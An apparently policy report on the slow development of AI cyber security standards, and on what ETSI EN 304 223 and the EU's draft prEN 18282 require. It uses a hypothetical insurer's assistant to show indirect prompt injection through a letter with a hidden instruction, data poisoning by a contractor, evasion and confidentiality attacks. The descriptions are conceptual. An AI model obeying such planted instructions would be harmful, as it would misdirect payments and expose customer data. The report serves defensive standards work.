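The most familiar explanation is that standards take too long to develop. ISO27001security estimates that an ISO standard takes "about 3+ years" because so many parties have to agree. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, also calls the process slow and says ISO and IEC typically revise a standard only every five years. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, cite a 2017 CEN document that puts the median time from a request to a finished European standard at 28.5 months. In its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), DSIT said it had chosen ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is "usually fast".

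In May 2024, the closest thing to a general baseline was a CEN-CENELEC project at a preliminary stage. If slow procedures were the main cause of the delay, baseline requirements should have been going through comments and ballots at that point, and the bodies with the quickest procedures should have published first.

| Work | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Project begins, 2022 | International Standard, October 2026 | About 4 years |
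| ETSI's own work on securing AI | Group set up, October 2019 | No specification by January 2025 | Over 5 years |
| ETSI specification based on the UK code | Finished code, January 2025 | Technical specification, April 2025 | About 3 months |
| EN 304 223 | Finished code, January 2025 | European Standard, December 2025 | About 10 months |
| EN 304 223, with the UK's preparation | NCSC guidelines, November 2023 | European Standard, December 2025 | About 25 months |
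| European standards after a formal request | Request | Finished standard | Median of 28.5 months |
| prEN 18282, the EU's AI security standard | Request, May 2023 | Still a draft, May 2026 | 36 months, unfinished |

Comparing ISO/IEC's four years with ETSI's ten months would be unfair, because ETSI started with DSIT's finished code, while ISO/IEC had no text to work from. DSIT had based its code on guidelines that the NCSC and its foreign partners published in November 2023. Counted from then, EN 304 223 took about 25 months, still around half as long as ISO/IEC 27090.

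Voting accounts for little of the difference. Under ISO/IEC's current rules, the vote on a proposal, one round of comments on a committee draft, the enquiry and the formal vote take 38 to 46 weeks in total, less than a quarter of the time ISO/IEC 27090 took. The enquiry draft, which BSI's *Draft ISO/IEC 27090 Cybersecurity* (2025) dates to 16 April 2025, came after more than two years, most of which the experts spent writing and resolving comments. Publication came 15 months after the enquiry ended, although the formal vote takes only six weeks. This second delay does look procedural, since national bodies had already voted on the text once.

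ETSI is a better test of whether procedure caused the delay, because its procedure stayed the same while other things changed. Its experts on AI security could have used a quick route to publish a technical specification at any time, but they published none in more than five years. They then published one about three months after DSIT finished its code.

When the standards for the AI Act fell behind schedule, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They also agreed that a draft could skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry, with any comments held over for the next version. Both measures cut the time spent on writing and settling disagreements, which suggests that most of the time had gone into those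 two tasks.

### What a sponsor brings

The code that DSIT gave ETSI already had broad support. Agencies from 18 countries had endorsed the NCSC guidelines it was based on. DSIT then held a 12-week consultation that drew 123 responses. Of the 116 who answered the question about DSIT's overall plan, 80% agreed with it, and each of the draft's 12 principles had at least 83% support. DSIT also paid Kainos, an IT company, to write a guide to implementing the code. By January 2025, DSIT had already dealt with many of the objections that ETSI's members might otherwise have raised.

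ETSI's three months leave out some 14 months of drafting and persuasion by somebody else. This makes the headline comparison less trustworthy, but it supports the idea that a sponsor was missing. A government department can pay people to do this work, while a committee depends on experts whose employers lend them for part of their time.

ETSI's document may have been easier to agree on partly because it requires less. DSIT's 2024 draft recommended red teaming, in which skilled people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some respondents objected that this part was too prescriptive and that no agreed international framework for red teaming existed. DSIT replaced four provisions with two, on security testing and the use of independent testers. It also changed the ability to restore a known good state from a requirement to a recommendation. But other provisions became stricter. For example,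 giving users guidance on the secure use of a system went from "should" to "shall".

ISO/IEC 27090 goes into more technical detail. It covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on each, according to ISO27001security's page on *ISO/IEC 27090*. That gives experts more to disagree about, but they have less reason to argue over the wording because the standard is guidance that nobody will have to follow.

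After years of work and 13 reports on AI security, ETSI's committee could plausibly judge a text quickly, though the UK's draft shows little trace of those reports. DSIT listed no ETSI publications beside its principles, only ones from governments, companies and groups such as OWASP and MITRE. That proves little, because the literature review DSIT drew on had left out standards bodies' documents. But ETSI's experts already had most of this knowledge in 2023, and they had not used it to write requirements.

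The comparison still rests on one sponsor and one standards body. It also leaves open why no sponsor had come forward earlier.

### Defences that were hard to specify

One possible reason is that nobody knew what to require. Bezombes and colleagues raised this problem for poisoning and evasion attacks in 2023, and *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains it in more detail. A standard needs methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results, but the same model can give different outputs to the same input. Testers can reduce the variation by fixing the random seed and the software versions, but the test then often doesn't match real use.

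Harmful behaviour in generative systems can also arise from particular combinations of prompts and tools. Testers therefore learn little from a single score and need whole families of tests, which are hard to define precisely enough for two laboratories to reach similar results. Standards bodies also cannot set one pass mark for every sector. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Adam Leon Smith, who has worked on the European AI standards, similarly complains that the EU is asking for standards "in areas where there is no existing state of the art".

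Immature research explains only part of the delay. DSIT's draft of May 2024 already required access controls on models and data, asset tracking, a published process for reporting vulnerabilities and an incident management plan, none of which depends on unsolved research. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had gone further in 2021, when it published minimum requirements for the secure use of machine learning in cloud services, as Kilian and colleagues note. Bisconti and Galisai themselves propose that standards require documentation, logging and incident response, which they call "not novel in engineering".

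Immaturity explains why no standards body had specified how resistant to attack a model must be, and probably why DSIT retreated on red teaming. But it is a poor explanation for the lack of a list of basic measures.

### Vocabulary, management and trustworthiness first

Fort offers a different account, in which standards bodies concentrated first on terminology and had recently started to shift towards processes and management. It says measurement and product testing needed more work.

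ISO/IEC's publications fit this order well, since the standard on terms and concepts came out in 2022 and the one on management systems in 2023. ISO/IEC 27090 draws on both, which were new or unfinished while it was being written. ETSI's publications fit the order less well, since its vocabulary of threats came out after some of its other reports.

Standards bodies had a reason to start by defining terms. Bezombes and colleagues warned that without common terms, the first risk to cyber security "would be not understanding each other". Yet DSIT managed with very little vocabulary. The glossary in its call for views defined AI as products and services that are "adaptable" and "autonomous". Some terms caused trouble in the consultation, but DSIT made changes within months. For example, respondents objected to "data controller", which already has a meaning in data protection law, so DSIT changed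 it to "data custodian".

Security also had to compete with other aims. In March 2023 CEN-CENELEC's AI committee was preparing two new projects of its own to support the AI Act, one on managing risks and the other on trustworthiness, a broad heading that included accuracy, safety and transparency. ISO/IEC's AI committee had published 34 standards by February 2025 and was working on another 40, according to Kilian and colleagues. A committee with that output could probably have fitted in a security baseline if its members had made one a priority.

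### The belief that general standards were enough

Some of the people involved doubted that AI needed many requirements of its own. Bezombes and colleagues broadly held this view and recommended guidance on applying existing security standards to AI. ENISA repeated the recommendation in a presentation in February 2024.

People who believe this will first study whether existing measures work for AI, then write guidance, and write new requirements only where they find a gap. Standards bodies did much the same. Bezombes and colleagues say that much of the bodies' work rests on the reasoning that whenever something new appears, somebody has to find out whether and how existing provisions apply to it. ETSI followed the same logic when it decided to begin with reports.

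Some people who could have started work on a baseline also held this view. Scott Cadzow, who co-wrote ENISA's report, was chairing ETSI's AI security committee when it published the UK-based specification in April 2025. He called it "a global first in setting a clear baseline for securing AI" at the time, as quoted in UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. The two positions are compatible, because the ENISA report had also listed gaps in the general standards. But in 2023 its first recommendations were for common terms and guidance.

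Some respondents to DSIT's consultation still held this belief in 2024. Of those who answered the question about DSIT's plan, 11% (about 13 respondents) opposed it. Not all of them gave reasons, but one of the common ones was that no new standard was needed.

### Two sets of committees

AI security belongs to two fields, AI and cyber security, and standards bodies have separate committees for them. At ISO/IEC, subcommittee SC 42 covers AI and SC 27 covers security. At CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 covers AI and JTC 13 covers cyber security. According to Bezombes and colleagues, JTC 13 mainly adopts international security standards, while JTC 21 treats security as part of trustworthiness. They recommended formal links between the two sides to avoid duplicated work.

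In a November 2025 presentation, Sebastian Hallensleben (2025), who chaired JTC 21, still listed the interplay between the "worlds" of safety and security among the committee's challenges. JTC 21 had set up a special group to keep its standards coherent. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) raises a similar concern about ISO/IEC, whose committees often work at different times, with no guarantee that their standards will agree.

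Committees on both sides took up AI security. SC 27 began ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, and CEN-CENELEC had a project on AI-specific vulnerabilities by early 2024. The division between committees may have caused duplicated work and some delay, but it cannot explain why ETSI's group, which dealt only with AI security, didn't write requirements either.

### Who can afford to take part

Experts need time, travel and a patient employer to take part in a committee. Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI. They report that large companies dominate the committees and that American technology and consulting firms often form the majority. Small firms, universities and civil society groups struggle to find the resources. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, reports that most of its experts thought the barriers in JTC 21 were too high for civil society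 to participate meaningfully.

This evidence is weaker than the number of publications makes it look. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also says that JTC 21's members come largely from industry, but it cites Kilian and colleagues for this, so it does not independently confirm the claim. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI association, so he has an interest in how the standards turn out. CEN-CENELEC, which also has an interest, describes the participation in JTC 21 as the widest ever in European AI standardisation. Critics took their concerns about the mix of experts to the European Ombudsman.

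The committees are unlikely to have had a general shortage of experts, which is some evidence that cost did not keep the work from starting. Kilian and colleagues count more than 300 experts in JTC 21 and over 1,000 in the national committees that mirror its work. However, few of them may know much about security, and the figures come from a time when the AI Act had already given companies a strong reason to attend.

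The argument is also that an expert employed by an AI company has little reason to propose a requirement that the company will then have to meet. But large companies can also gain from requirements. Kilian and colleagues argue that helping to write standards gives these companies influence over the text and a head start in complying with it, and that they can bear a fixed cost more easily than a small rival can.

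There is no sign that companies blocked a proposal for an AI security baseline before 2024. When DSIT proposed one, organisations sent in 68% of the responses, and most respondents were in favour. Some wanted it to be less prescriptive, while others wanted the government to make it compulsory immediately. This suggests that companies were willing to accept a modest voluntary baseline rather than determined to prevent one. The responses are also consistent with each company preferring that someone else write it.

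### No law or buyer asking

Fort points out that ISO and IEC respond to market need, as shown by the proposals their members approve, rather than setting their own agendas. ETSI depends on its members in a similar way. Someone therefore had to want a baseline enough to propose it, and the IFF survey suggests that buyers were putting little pressure on suppliers.

If a lack of demand caused the delay, work on requirements should have begun soon after somebody with authority asked for it, and the dates fit. In March 2023, JTC 21 was preparing two new projects, neither of them mainly about security. The European Commission formally requested AI standards that May, according to its research service, the JRC, and by early 2024 CEN-CENELEC had added the project on AI-specific vulnerabilities. At ETSI, the request came from DSIT. In both cases a public authority, not a company or a group of buyers,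 prompted the work.

Asking for a standard was not enough to produce one quickly. Three years after the Commission's request, the EU's AI security standard was still a draft, whereas DSIT supplied a text and had a European Standard within a year. The Commission had set a harder task, since its standard has to match the provisions of a law and deal with high-risk systems, and it had also asked others to write the text.

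### How the explanations rank

The table puts the best-supported explanation first.

| Rank | Explanation | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No law or buyer demanded a baseline, so nobody sponsored a text | Standards bodies act on proposals, and ETSI published a specification within months of the UK finishing its code | An earlier text would also have succeeded |
| 2 | People thought general standards sufficient | ENISA's experts argued this in 2023 | Their view kept others from proposing requirements |
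| 3 | Vocabulary, management and trustworthiness came first | ISO/IEC published in roughly this order | Requirements had to wait their turn |
| 4 | Defences were immature | Agreed tests were lacking, and DSIT cut back its provisions on red teaming | This also held up basic measures |
| 5 | Procedures were slow | ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years | A baseline was among the delayed documents |
| 6 | Taking part was costly and companies had little reason to volunteer | Small firms and civil society find it hard to take part | Companies' motives affected what the committees worked on |
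| 7 | The subject fell between committees | AI and security have separate committees | A proposal was lost between them |

The second explanation has the best written evidence, because people close to the work set it out before DSIT made its complaint. The first ranks higher because it explains both ETSI's long period without requirements and its sudden speed in 2025. The two may also be connected, since someone who thinks general standards are enough is unlikely to sponsor a new one. If ETSI's members had in fact rejected an earlier proposal for requirements, the first explanation would lose much of its support, and companies' motives would rank higher.

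## What does the ETSI baseline standard, EN 304 223, require?

EN 304 223 contains 72 provisions for organisations that build or run AI systems, and 49 of them include a requirement. It is firmest on supply chains, infrastructure and keeping users informed. Most of its provisions on testing and monitoring are only recommendations, and it sets no measurable level of resistance to attack.

### From guidelines to a European Standard

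The text started as advice in guidelines that the NCSC published in 2023 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other partners. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), the guidelines were mainly for providers of AI systems that use hosted models or query external ones through application programming interfaces (APIs). DSIT's draft code of May 2024 covered a wider group of organisations and turned the advice into 73 provisions, 43 of which use the word "shall".

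In the consultation that followed, DSIT gave every response the same weight when it reported 80% support for its plan. techUK (2024), a trade association with more than 1,000 member companies, sent one response. Its members broadly supported the principles, but most of those who contributed saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to apply existing standards to AI first, then look for gaps. They also thought the draft was too immature to become an international standard.

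techUK also argued that a code of practice should contain only recommendations, and that a text with requirements needed the procedures of a standards body, such as a set process for resolving comments. Taking the code to ETSI answered this objection, at least in form.

Other opponents of the plan wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory at once. DSIT argued that it needed better evidence and more international agreement before regulating, so the voluntary code and the global standard should come first.

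DSIT valued ETSI's speed, free standards and openness to industry. It also saw an advantage for companies that adopted the UK code early, because it expected them to comply at least partly with the later standard. One techUK member thought the US and China were very unlikely to accept a standard from a European body, and would have preferred the UK to work directly with NIST. Companies in any country can still choose to use a European Standard.

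The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) came out on 31 January, four months after DSIT planned to send a text to ETSI. In April ETSI (2025) published it as technical specification TS 104 223, with almost identical provisions and some notes linking its roles to those in the EU AI Act. National bodies voted on the European Standard from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted it the day the vote closed. The vote gave the text wider approval but left the April provisions unchanged.

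### What changed after the consultation

DSIT made the substantive changes between its draft and its final code. The number of provisions fell from 73 to 72 and the number with a "shall" rose from 43 to 49, but several of the duties became less specific.

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Security training material | Must review at least every six months | Must review regularly |
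| Resistance to attack | No general duty | Must design systems to withstand attacks on AI |
| Access controls | Must adopt appropriate controls | Must evaluate existing controls and identify appropriate measures |
| Safeguards around a model's outputs | Must provide them through non-AI components and processes | No such duty; should enable human oversight |
| Public training data | Must validate that it will not compromise security | Must document where it came from and how the model uses it |
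| Logs | Should record all inputs and outputs | Must record system and user actions |
| Cryptographic hashes | Should include them in documentation | Must release them with model components |
| End of life | Nothing | Must dispose of data and models securely |

The most important loss is the duty to provide safeguards through "non-AI components and processes", such as the insurer's check on bank accounts. DSIT rewrote this whole principle, saying that some respondents had misread its purpose and others thought it too burdensome.

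DSIT also decided against adding more detailed provisions, partly because "a majority" had found the draft detailed enough. Only 45% had, while 32% had not and 23% did not know. Even among those who said yes, the most common comment was a request for more detail or guidance.

DSIT added the end-of-life principle because some respondents had asked for it and because it wanted to match an international definition of the AI life cycle that can include this stage. When an organisation decommissions a system, it must involve the data custodian and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The provision on transfers is oddly worded, because it says an organisation that decides to "transfer or share ownership" of a model must securely dispose of it, although anyone sharing a model presumably wants to keep using it.

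### Who has to do what

EN 304 223 defines five roles. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system. System operators deploy or maintain it. Data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it, or set the policies for its use. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. Affected entities are people and technologies that the system affects only indirectly.

One organisation can have several roles. The insurer is a system operator because it runs the assistant, a data custodian because it controls the old letters, and a developer because it fine-tuned the model it bought. DSIT had open-source models in mind when it added "adapting" to the definition of a developer, but neither DSIT nor ETSI defined the word, so it is unclear whether a firm that only writes a system prompt takes on a developer's duties.

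End-users have a single duty, which is to protect sensitive data such as training data. Most of them will never see any.

The definition of affected entities covers only those who are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Someone who posts a claim to the insurer does not use the assistant but is directly affected by the decision, and so is neither an end-user nor an affected entity. This gap matters little in practice, because the only provision that mentions affected entities is a recommendation to support them during and after a security incident.

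### The 13 principles

The first four principles cover secure design. Principle 1 requires organisations to include AI in their security training, fit the training to each person's job and teach developers secure coding for AI.

Principle 2 concerns design. Before creating a system, an organisation must document why it needs the system, what security risks the system brings and how to reduce them. It must also keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts, assess outside components and providers, and limit the system's permissions on other systems.

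Principle 3 requires organisations to analyse threats and to revisit that analysis whenever they introduce or change a setting. They must also manage the risk from functions they don't need, such as a model's ability to process sound in a product that handles only text. Developers who cannot resolve a threat must tell operators, who must tell end-users.

Principle 4, on human responsibility, has one requirement. If a firm relies on human oversight to control a risk, it must build and verify technical measures that support that oversight.

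The next five principles, which contain 31 of the 72 provisions, cover secure development. Principle 5 requires an inventory of assets and the connections between them, version control, plans for recovering from attacks on AI, and protection for sensitive data.

Under principle 6, developers must create separate environments for developing and tuning models and keep non-public training data inside them. They must also protect any API they offer to outsiders. Both developers and operators must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and have tested plans for incidents and recovery.

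Principle 7 covers the supply chain. Operators may use a poorly documented or poorly secured model, but they must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls to reduce it and share the justification with end-users. They must also announce model updates in advance.

Principle 8 requires developers to document the system's design and the sources of public training data. Principle 9 requires developers to test a system as part of a security assessment before releasing it, and operators to test it before deploying it.

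The only principle for secure deployment is principle 10, on communication. Operators must tell end-users where and how the system uses and stores their data, and give them guidance that covers how to use the system, its limitations and its likely failures.

Principles 11 and 12 cover maintenance. Developers must provide security updates "where possible", and operators must pass them on and keep logs. Principle 13 covers end of life.

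| Principle | Provisions | With a "shall" | Only a "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2. Design for security | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 3. Threats and risks | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 4. Human responsibility | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Assets | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 6. Infrastructure | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7. Supply chain | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8. Documentation | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9. Testing and evaluation | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 10. Communication with users | 5 | 4 | 1 |
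| 11. Updates | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 12. Monitoring | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 13. Disposal | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 49 | 23 |

The total matches the figure ETSI (2025) gave when it launched the technical specification. Four of the 49 provisions with a "shall" also contain a "should". Provisions vary in size, since some contain several duties and others only part of one. About half of the 49 concern training, assessment, planning, documentation or informing other people, rather than technical protection.

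Seven of the ten provisions on testing and monitoring are recommendations. They include using independent testers, sharing test results with operators, checking whether outputs reveal training data, and watching for changes in a model's behaviour. The standard requires operators to keep logs but only recommends analysing them.

### Applying the standard to the insurer

This is how the main provisions bear on the four attacks against the insurer's assistant.

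| Attack | The insurer must | The insurer should |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Limit the assistant's permissions to what it needs; back up the claims handler's approval with technical measures | Check that outputs do not give users unintended influence over the system |
| Evasion | Test the assistant before deployment | Use independent testers; test again after a major update |
| Confidentiality attack | Protect the online interface; ensure that the assistant's use suits the sensitivity of the letters it learned from | Check whether outputs reveal training data |
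| Data poisoning | Track and version its data and models; keep the training letters in a separate environment | Record the sources of fine-tuning data; be able to restore a clean version |

The requirement on human oversight could help a lot here. The insurer would have to build a technical measure, such as a payment screen that highlights any change of bank account, and verify that it works, not just tell a tired claims handler to read every draft.

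The standard leaves a gap on poisoning. It requires developers to document where they obtained public training data. For the insurer's training letters, which are private, it requires an audit trail of how the insurer manages the dataset but only recommends recording the sources. The insurer could therefore comply without being able to tell which examples came from the dishonest contractor.

The duty to warn users could also help attackers. No developer can fully prevent prompt injection, so the model's supplier must tell the insurer about the threat, and the insurer must tell its end-users. These include claims handlers, who need to know, and brokers who use the online interface, one of whom is dishonest. ETSI recommends giving "detailed descriptions of the risks" and makes no exception for details that an attacker could use.

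To show that it complies, the insurer would have to produce its initial assessment of need and risk, threat analysis, asset inventory, audit trails, incident and recovery plans, vulnerability disclosure policy and user guidance. It would also need evidence that it had trained its staff, tested the assistant and checked its suppliers. A firm with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate will probably already have versions of several of these documents, but it would have to extend them to cover models, training data and prompts.

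### Where the text is weak

EN 304 223 sets no numerical requirements that an assessor could measure a system against. It has no deadline for security updates, no minimum number of tests and no pass mark. The draft's one time limit, six months for reviewing training material, was removed because DSIT did not want to be too prescriptive. The lack of agreed tests explains why there is no pass mark, but it does not explain why there is no deadline for publishing a fix or minimum period for keeping logs, since setting those does not depend on unsolved research.

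Many provisions also leave the level of protection to the organisation's judgement. For example, developers must give confidential model weights "proportionate protections", and operators choose controls according to cost and their tolerance for risk. The duty to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" has no qualifier, which makes it harder to apply. Hardly any language model could meet it if it is read literally, because attackers who adapt their methods get past most defences, while a loose reading would let a developer comply by adding one filter.

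The provision on access controls is weak for a different reason. It requires developers and operators to "identify appropriate measures", but not to put them in place. A separate duty to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access covers part of this gap.

ETSI names indirect prompt injection in the introduction but in none of the 72 provisions. The recommendation on threat modelling gives other examples: data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). The standard still covers prompt injection, because ETSI defines an adversarial attack as the use of specially crafted inputs to cause errors or "unintended outcomes", and a letter with a hidden instruction fits that definition. But a developer who reads only the provisions will not learn that this attack needs special attention or that filtering cannot fully stop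 it.

The standard does not mention AI agents. Its limit on permissions applies to them, but it is too coarse to prevent the insurer's problem. The assistant handles letters from many customers over a week, so the insurer can argue that it needs access to every policy. The standard does not require that access to shrink while the assistant is reading one customer's letter. It also has no general requirement that a person approve an agent's most damaging actions. The logging requirement has a similar weakness, because a log of "system and user actions" might show that the assistant drafted a payment but omit the letter that caused it.

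ETSI notes that some of the provisions for developers are "less applicable" to open-source models, but the standard does not list which ones. It also does not require companies to follow any other document to conform, including ISO/IEC 27001. DSIT expected firms to follow its software code as well, but EN 304 223 does not include that expectation. A company could therefore claim to meet the AI baseline while its conventional security was poor, though some provisions refer to broader software security practices.

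One provision of EN 304 223 warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls an organisation applies. This is more realistic than Scott Cadzow's statement at the standard's launch that organisations could now have "full confidence" in AI systems that are resilient and secure by design (ETSI, 2026).

### The case for broad principles

DSIT kept the text general for two main reasons. Detailed provisions go out of date, so it moved one about the characteristics that make machine learning systems complex to its guide. A short text is also less daunting for small firms. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62% expected the requirements to have financial or other effects on them, although very few gave figures. techUK also worried about the burden on small firms, especially if they had to follow several overlapping codes.

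The first reason, durability, is partly convincing. The broad definition of an adversarial attack covers prompt injection without naming it, and will probably cover attacks not yet invented. A list of forbidden phrases would have been out of date within weeks. But durability cannot justify dropping the duty to have safeguards outside the model. That duty was not tied to any particular technology, and would apply to an AI agent today as well as it did to a chatbot in 2024.

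The argument about small firms is less convincing. A large company can hire people to work out what "proportionate" means, while a small one may need explicit instructions. A small buyer faces the same difficulty when a supplier claims to conform. For these firms, a few exact requirements could be cheaper to follow than 49 general ones.

DSIT responded by putting the detail in a separate guide. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered TR 104 128, is 74 pages long, compared with the standard's 16, and gives examples for each of the 72 provisions. It grew out of the guide that Kainos wrote for DSIT. Keeping the examples separate is sensible because ETSI can revise them without reopening the standard. However, the guide is a technical report and its examples are not requirements, so a supplier can ignore all of them and still claim to meet the standard.

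In January 2026 ETSI announced another report, TR 104 159, which was to apply the standard's principles to generative AI and be more prescriptive "where necessary". The announcement listed deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright as its subjects, but not prompt injection or agents. Apart from confidentiality, the listed subjects mostly concern what people do with a system's output, not how attackers get into the system. A separate document, TS 104 216, covers conformity assessment.

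### Adoption since December 2025

Some national bodies adopted EN 304 223 months before the September 2026 deadline. It took effect as an Estonian standard on 31 December 2025. Slovenia adopted it on 6 January 2026, after a public enquiry that ended in November, according to iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). Nobody has published a count of the companies that use the standard.

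ETSI does not appear to have revised the standard since. The UK government had promised to update its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to mirror ETSI's text, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that this would happen soon. In May 2026 the code's web page still listed no update. The delay makes little practical difference because the provisions of the two texts are almost identical.

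## What will the EU AI Act's cyber security standard add?

The standard prEN 18282, still a draft in early December 2026, would turn a short legal duty into requirements arranged by type of attack, with matching tests. Companies that meet it could also gain a presumption of conformity, which EN 304 223 cannot give them. But it will cover only AI systems that EU law treats as high-risk, so it will not be a baseline for AI in general.

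### The duty in Article 15(5)

The AI Act lists some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. It also treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or is itself one of those products, as some medical devices are.

Article 15(5) requires these systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Security measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must also prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five specific problems:

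- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which is tampering with ready-made components used in training, such as a downloaded model
- evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws, a term the Act does not define

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

The insurer's claims assistant is probably not high-risk, because the Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims handling. If the insurer also built a tool to set health insurance premiums, that tool would be high-risk and the insurer would be its provider. The standard is supposed to specify how much testing is enough and what rate of successful attacks is acceptable, which the insurer could not tell from the Act alone.

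### From request to draft

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act became law, and replaced the request in 2025 with one that matches the final text. The new request covers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15, as well as quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC must report progress every six months.

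Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, gave the security standard to its Working Group 5. The committee had a preliminary project on the subject by early 2024, but the current project started on 5 November 2024, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). That was about halfway through the three years between the request and the draft.

Seven European Commission officials have registered with JTC 21 as observers, who can advise but not vote or draft. Five come from the unit that supervises the AI Act and one from the unit for cyber security and digital privacy. The Commission describes the cyber security official as less actively involved.

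In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the drafts' structure and scope, and how the drafts fitted together. The Commission will use the same checklist they used before it cites any of the standards in the Official Journal. According to the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and set requirements for the product rather than for the company's competence or resources.

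The Commission had also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, could satisfy the Act's article on quality management. It decided against this because the standard and the Act differ in their aims and their ideas of risk. The Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas an organisation using a management system standard looks mainly at risks to its own objectives.

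Some of the same tension remains in prEN 18282. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the text of the draft, takes its general definition of risk from the Act. But its definition of cyber security risk refers to "loss or disruption", and a note adds that threats may "cause harm to an organization". If an attacker extracts one customer's medical history from the insurer's pricing tool, the customer may lose a great deal even though the insurer loses very little. The introduction does mention harm to health and fundamental rights, so the drafters may have dealt with this elsewhere, but if they have not, the Commission has a reason to object.

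### What is in prEN 18282

CEN and CENELEC's free sample of the draft standard contains the first 13 of about 55 pages. All the requirements come later, so the sample shows which subjects they cover and roughly how much space each subject gets, but not how strict the requirements are. DIN sells the full draft from €149.80.

| Part | Subject | In the free sample |
|---|---|---|
| Foreword and introduction | Purpose and principles for applying the standard | In full |
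| Clauses 1 and 2 | Scope; other standards that a user must apply (none) | In full |
| Clause 3 | Definitions | Mostly |
| Clause 4 | Abbreviations | Heading only |
| Clause 5 | Overall framework and required outcomes | Headings only |
| Clause 6 | Circumstances | Headings only |
| Clause 7 | Vulnerabilities | Headings only |
| Clause 8 | Threats | Headings only |
| Clause 9 | Risks | Headings only |
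| Clause 10 | Measures | Headings only |
| Clause 11 | Verification and testing | Headings only |
| Clause 12 | Documentation | Headings only |
| Annexes | Guidance, a list of AI-specific assets, links to the AI Act | Headings only |

Clauses 6 to 10 follow the order in which a provider would work. The insurer would first establish what its pricing tool is for, which assets need protection and how the tool will operate. It would then look for vulnerabilities, such as a dependence on data from outside brokers, and for threats that could exploit them, such as a broker who submits false records to lower certain customers' premiums. Next it would decide which of the resulting risks matter, and finally select measures against them.

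This makes the standard risk-based, like some provisions of EN 304 223. Providers are meant to feed the results into the wider risk management process that the AI Act requires. JTC 21 is writing a separate standard for that process, and the cyber security draft does not set up a risk management system of its own.

Clause 10 is the longest, at about twelve pages. It takes the five problems from Article 15(5) one by one and has a heading for each of the Act's five verbs. Against poisoning by a broker, the insurer could:

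- prevent it by limiting who can submit training records
- detect it by looking for unusual patterns in them
- respond by taking the affected model out of use
- resolve it by retraining on clean data
- control it by capping how far the tool can move a premium without human approval

These examples are illustrations, because the draft's own measures are in the part that readers have to buy. In ISO/IEC 27002 a "control" is any security measure, but here it means one that limits the consequences of an attack over time, often while the system keeps running.

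CEN and CENELEC define data poisoning more broadly than usual, to include tampering with data that a system looks up while in use as well as with training data. A false document planted in the insurer's reference library would therefore qualify. Their definition of an adversarial example is narrower than ETSI's because it requires a "small perturbation" of a normal input, which describes a retouched photograph better than a letter with a hidden instruction.

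The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately, and Clause 10 ends with a section on generative AI, including large language models. This is an improvement on EN 304 223, whose provisions never mention prompt injection. But the section on generative AI is at most little more than a page long, compared with two or more pages for data poisoning, and it has no separate headings for the five kinds of measure. No heading in the draft mentions AI agents. Lawmakers drew up the Act's list of attacks when they were thinking mostly about models that classify or predict, and the draft keeps that emphasis.

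Leaving out conventional cyber security keeps the document short and avoids two sets of rules for passwords. However, Article 15(5) does not exclude conventional attacks, because an attacker who steals an administrator's password and changes the pricing tool's settings has also altered the tool's outputs. A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers, so a provider that meets prEN 18282 in full would still have to show that its conventional security is good enough.

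### Tests, and a way around the measures

Clause 11 has separate headings for testing resistance to poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks, and for red teaming. Other headings cover which events in a system's life trigger a test and what testers should assume the attacker knows. A test result means little without that assumption, because someone who has copied a model's weights can work out a deceptive input far more efficiently than someone who can only send queries and read the answers. EN 304 223 has nothing as detailed on testing.

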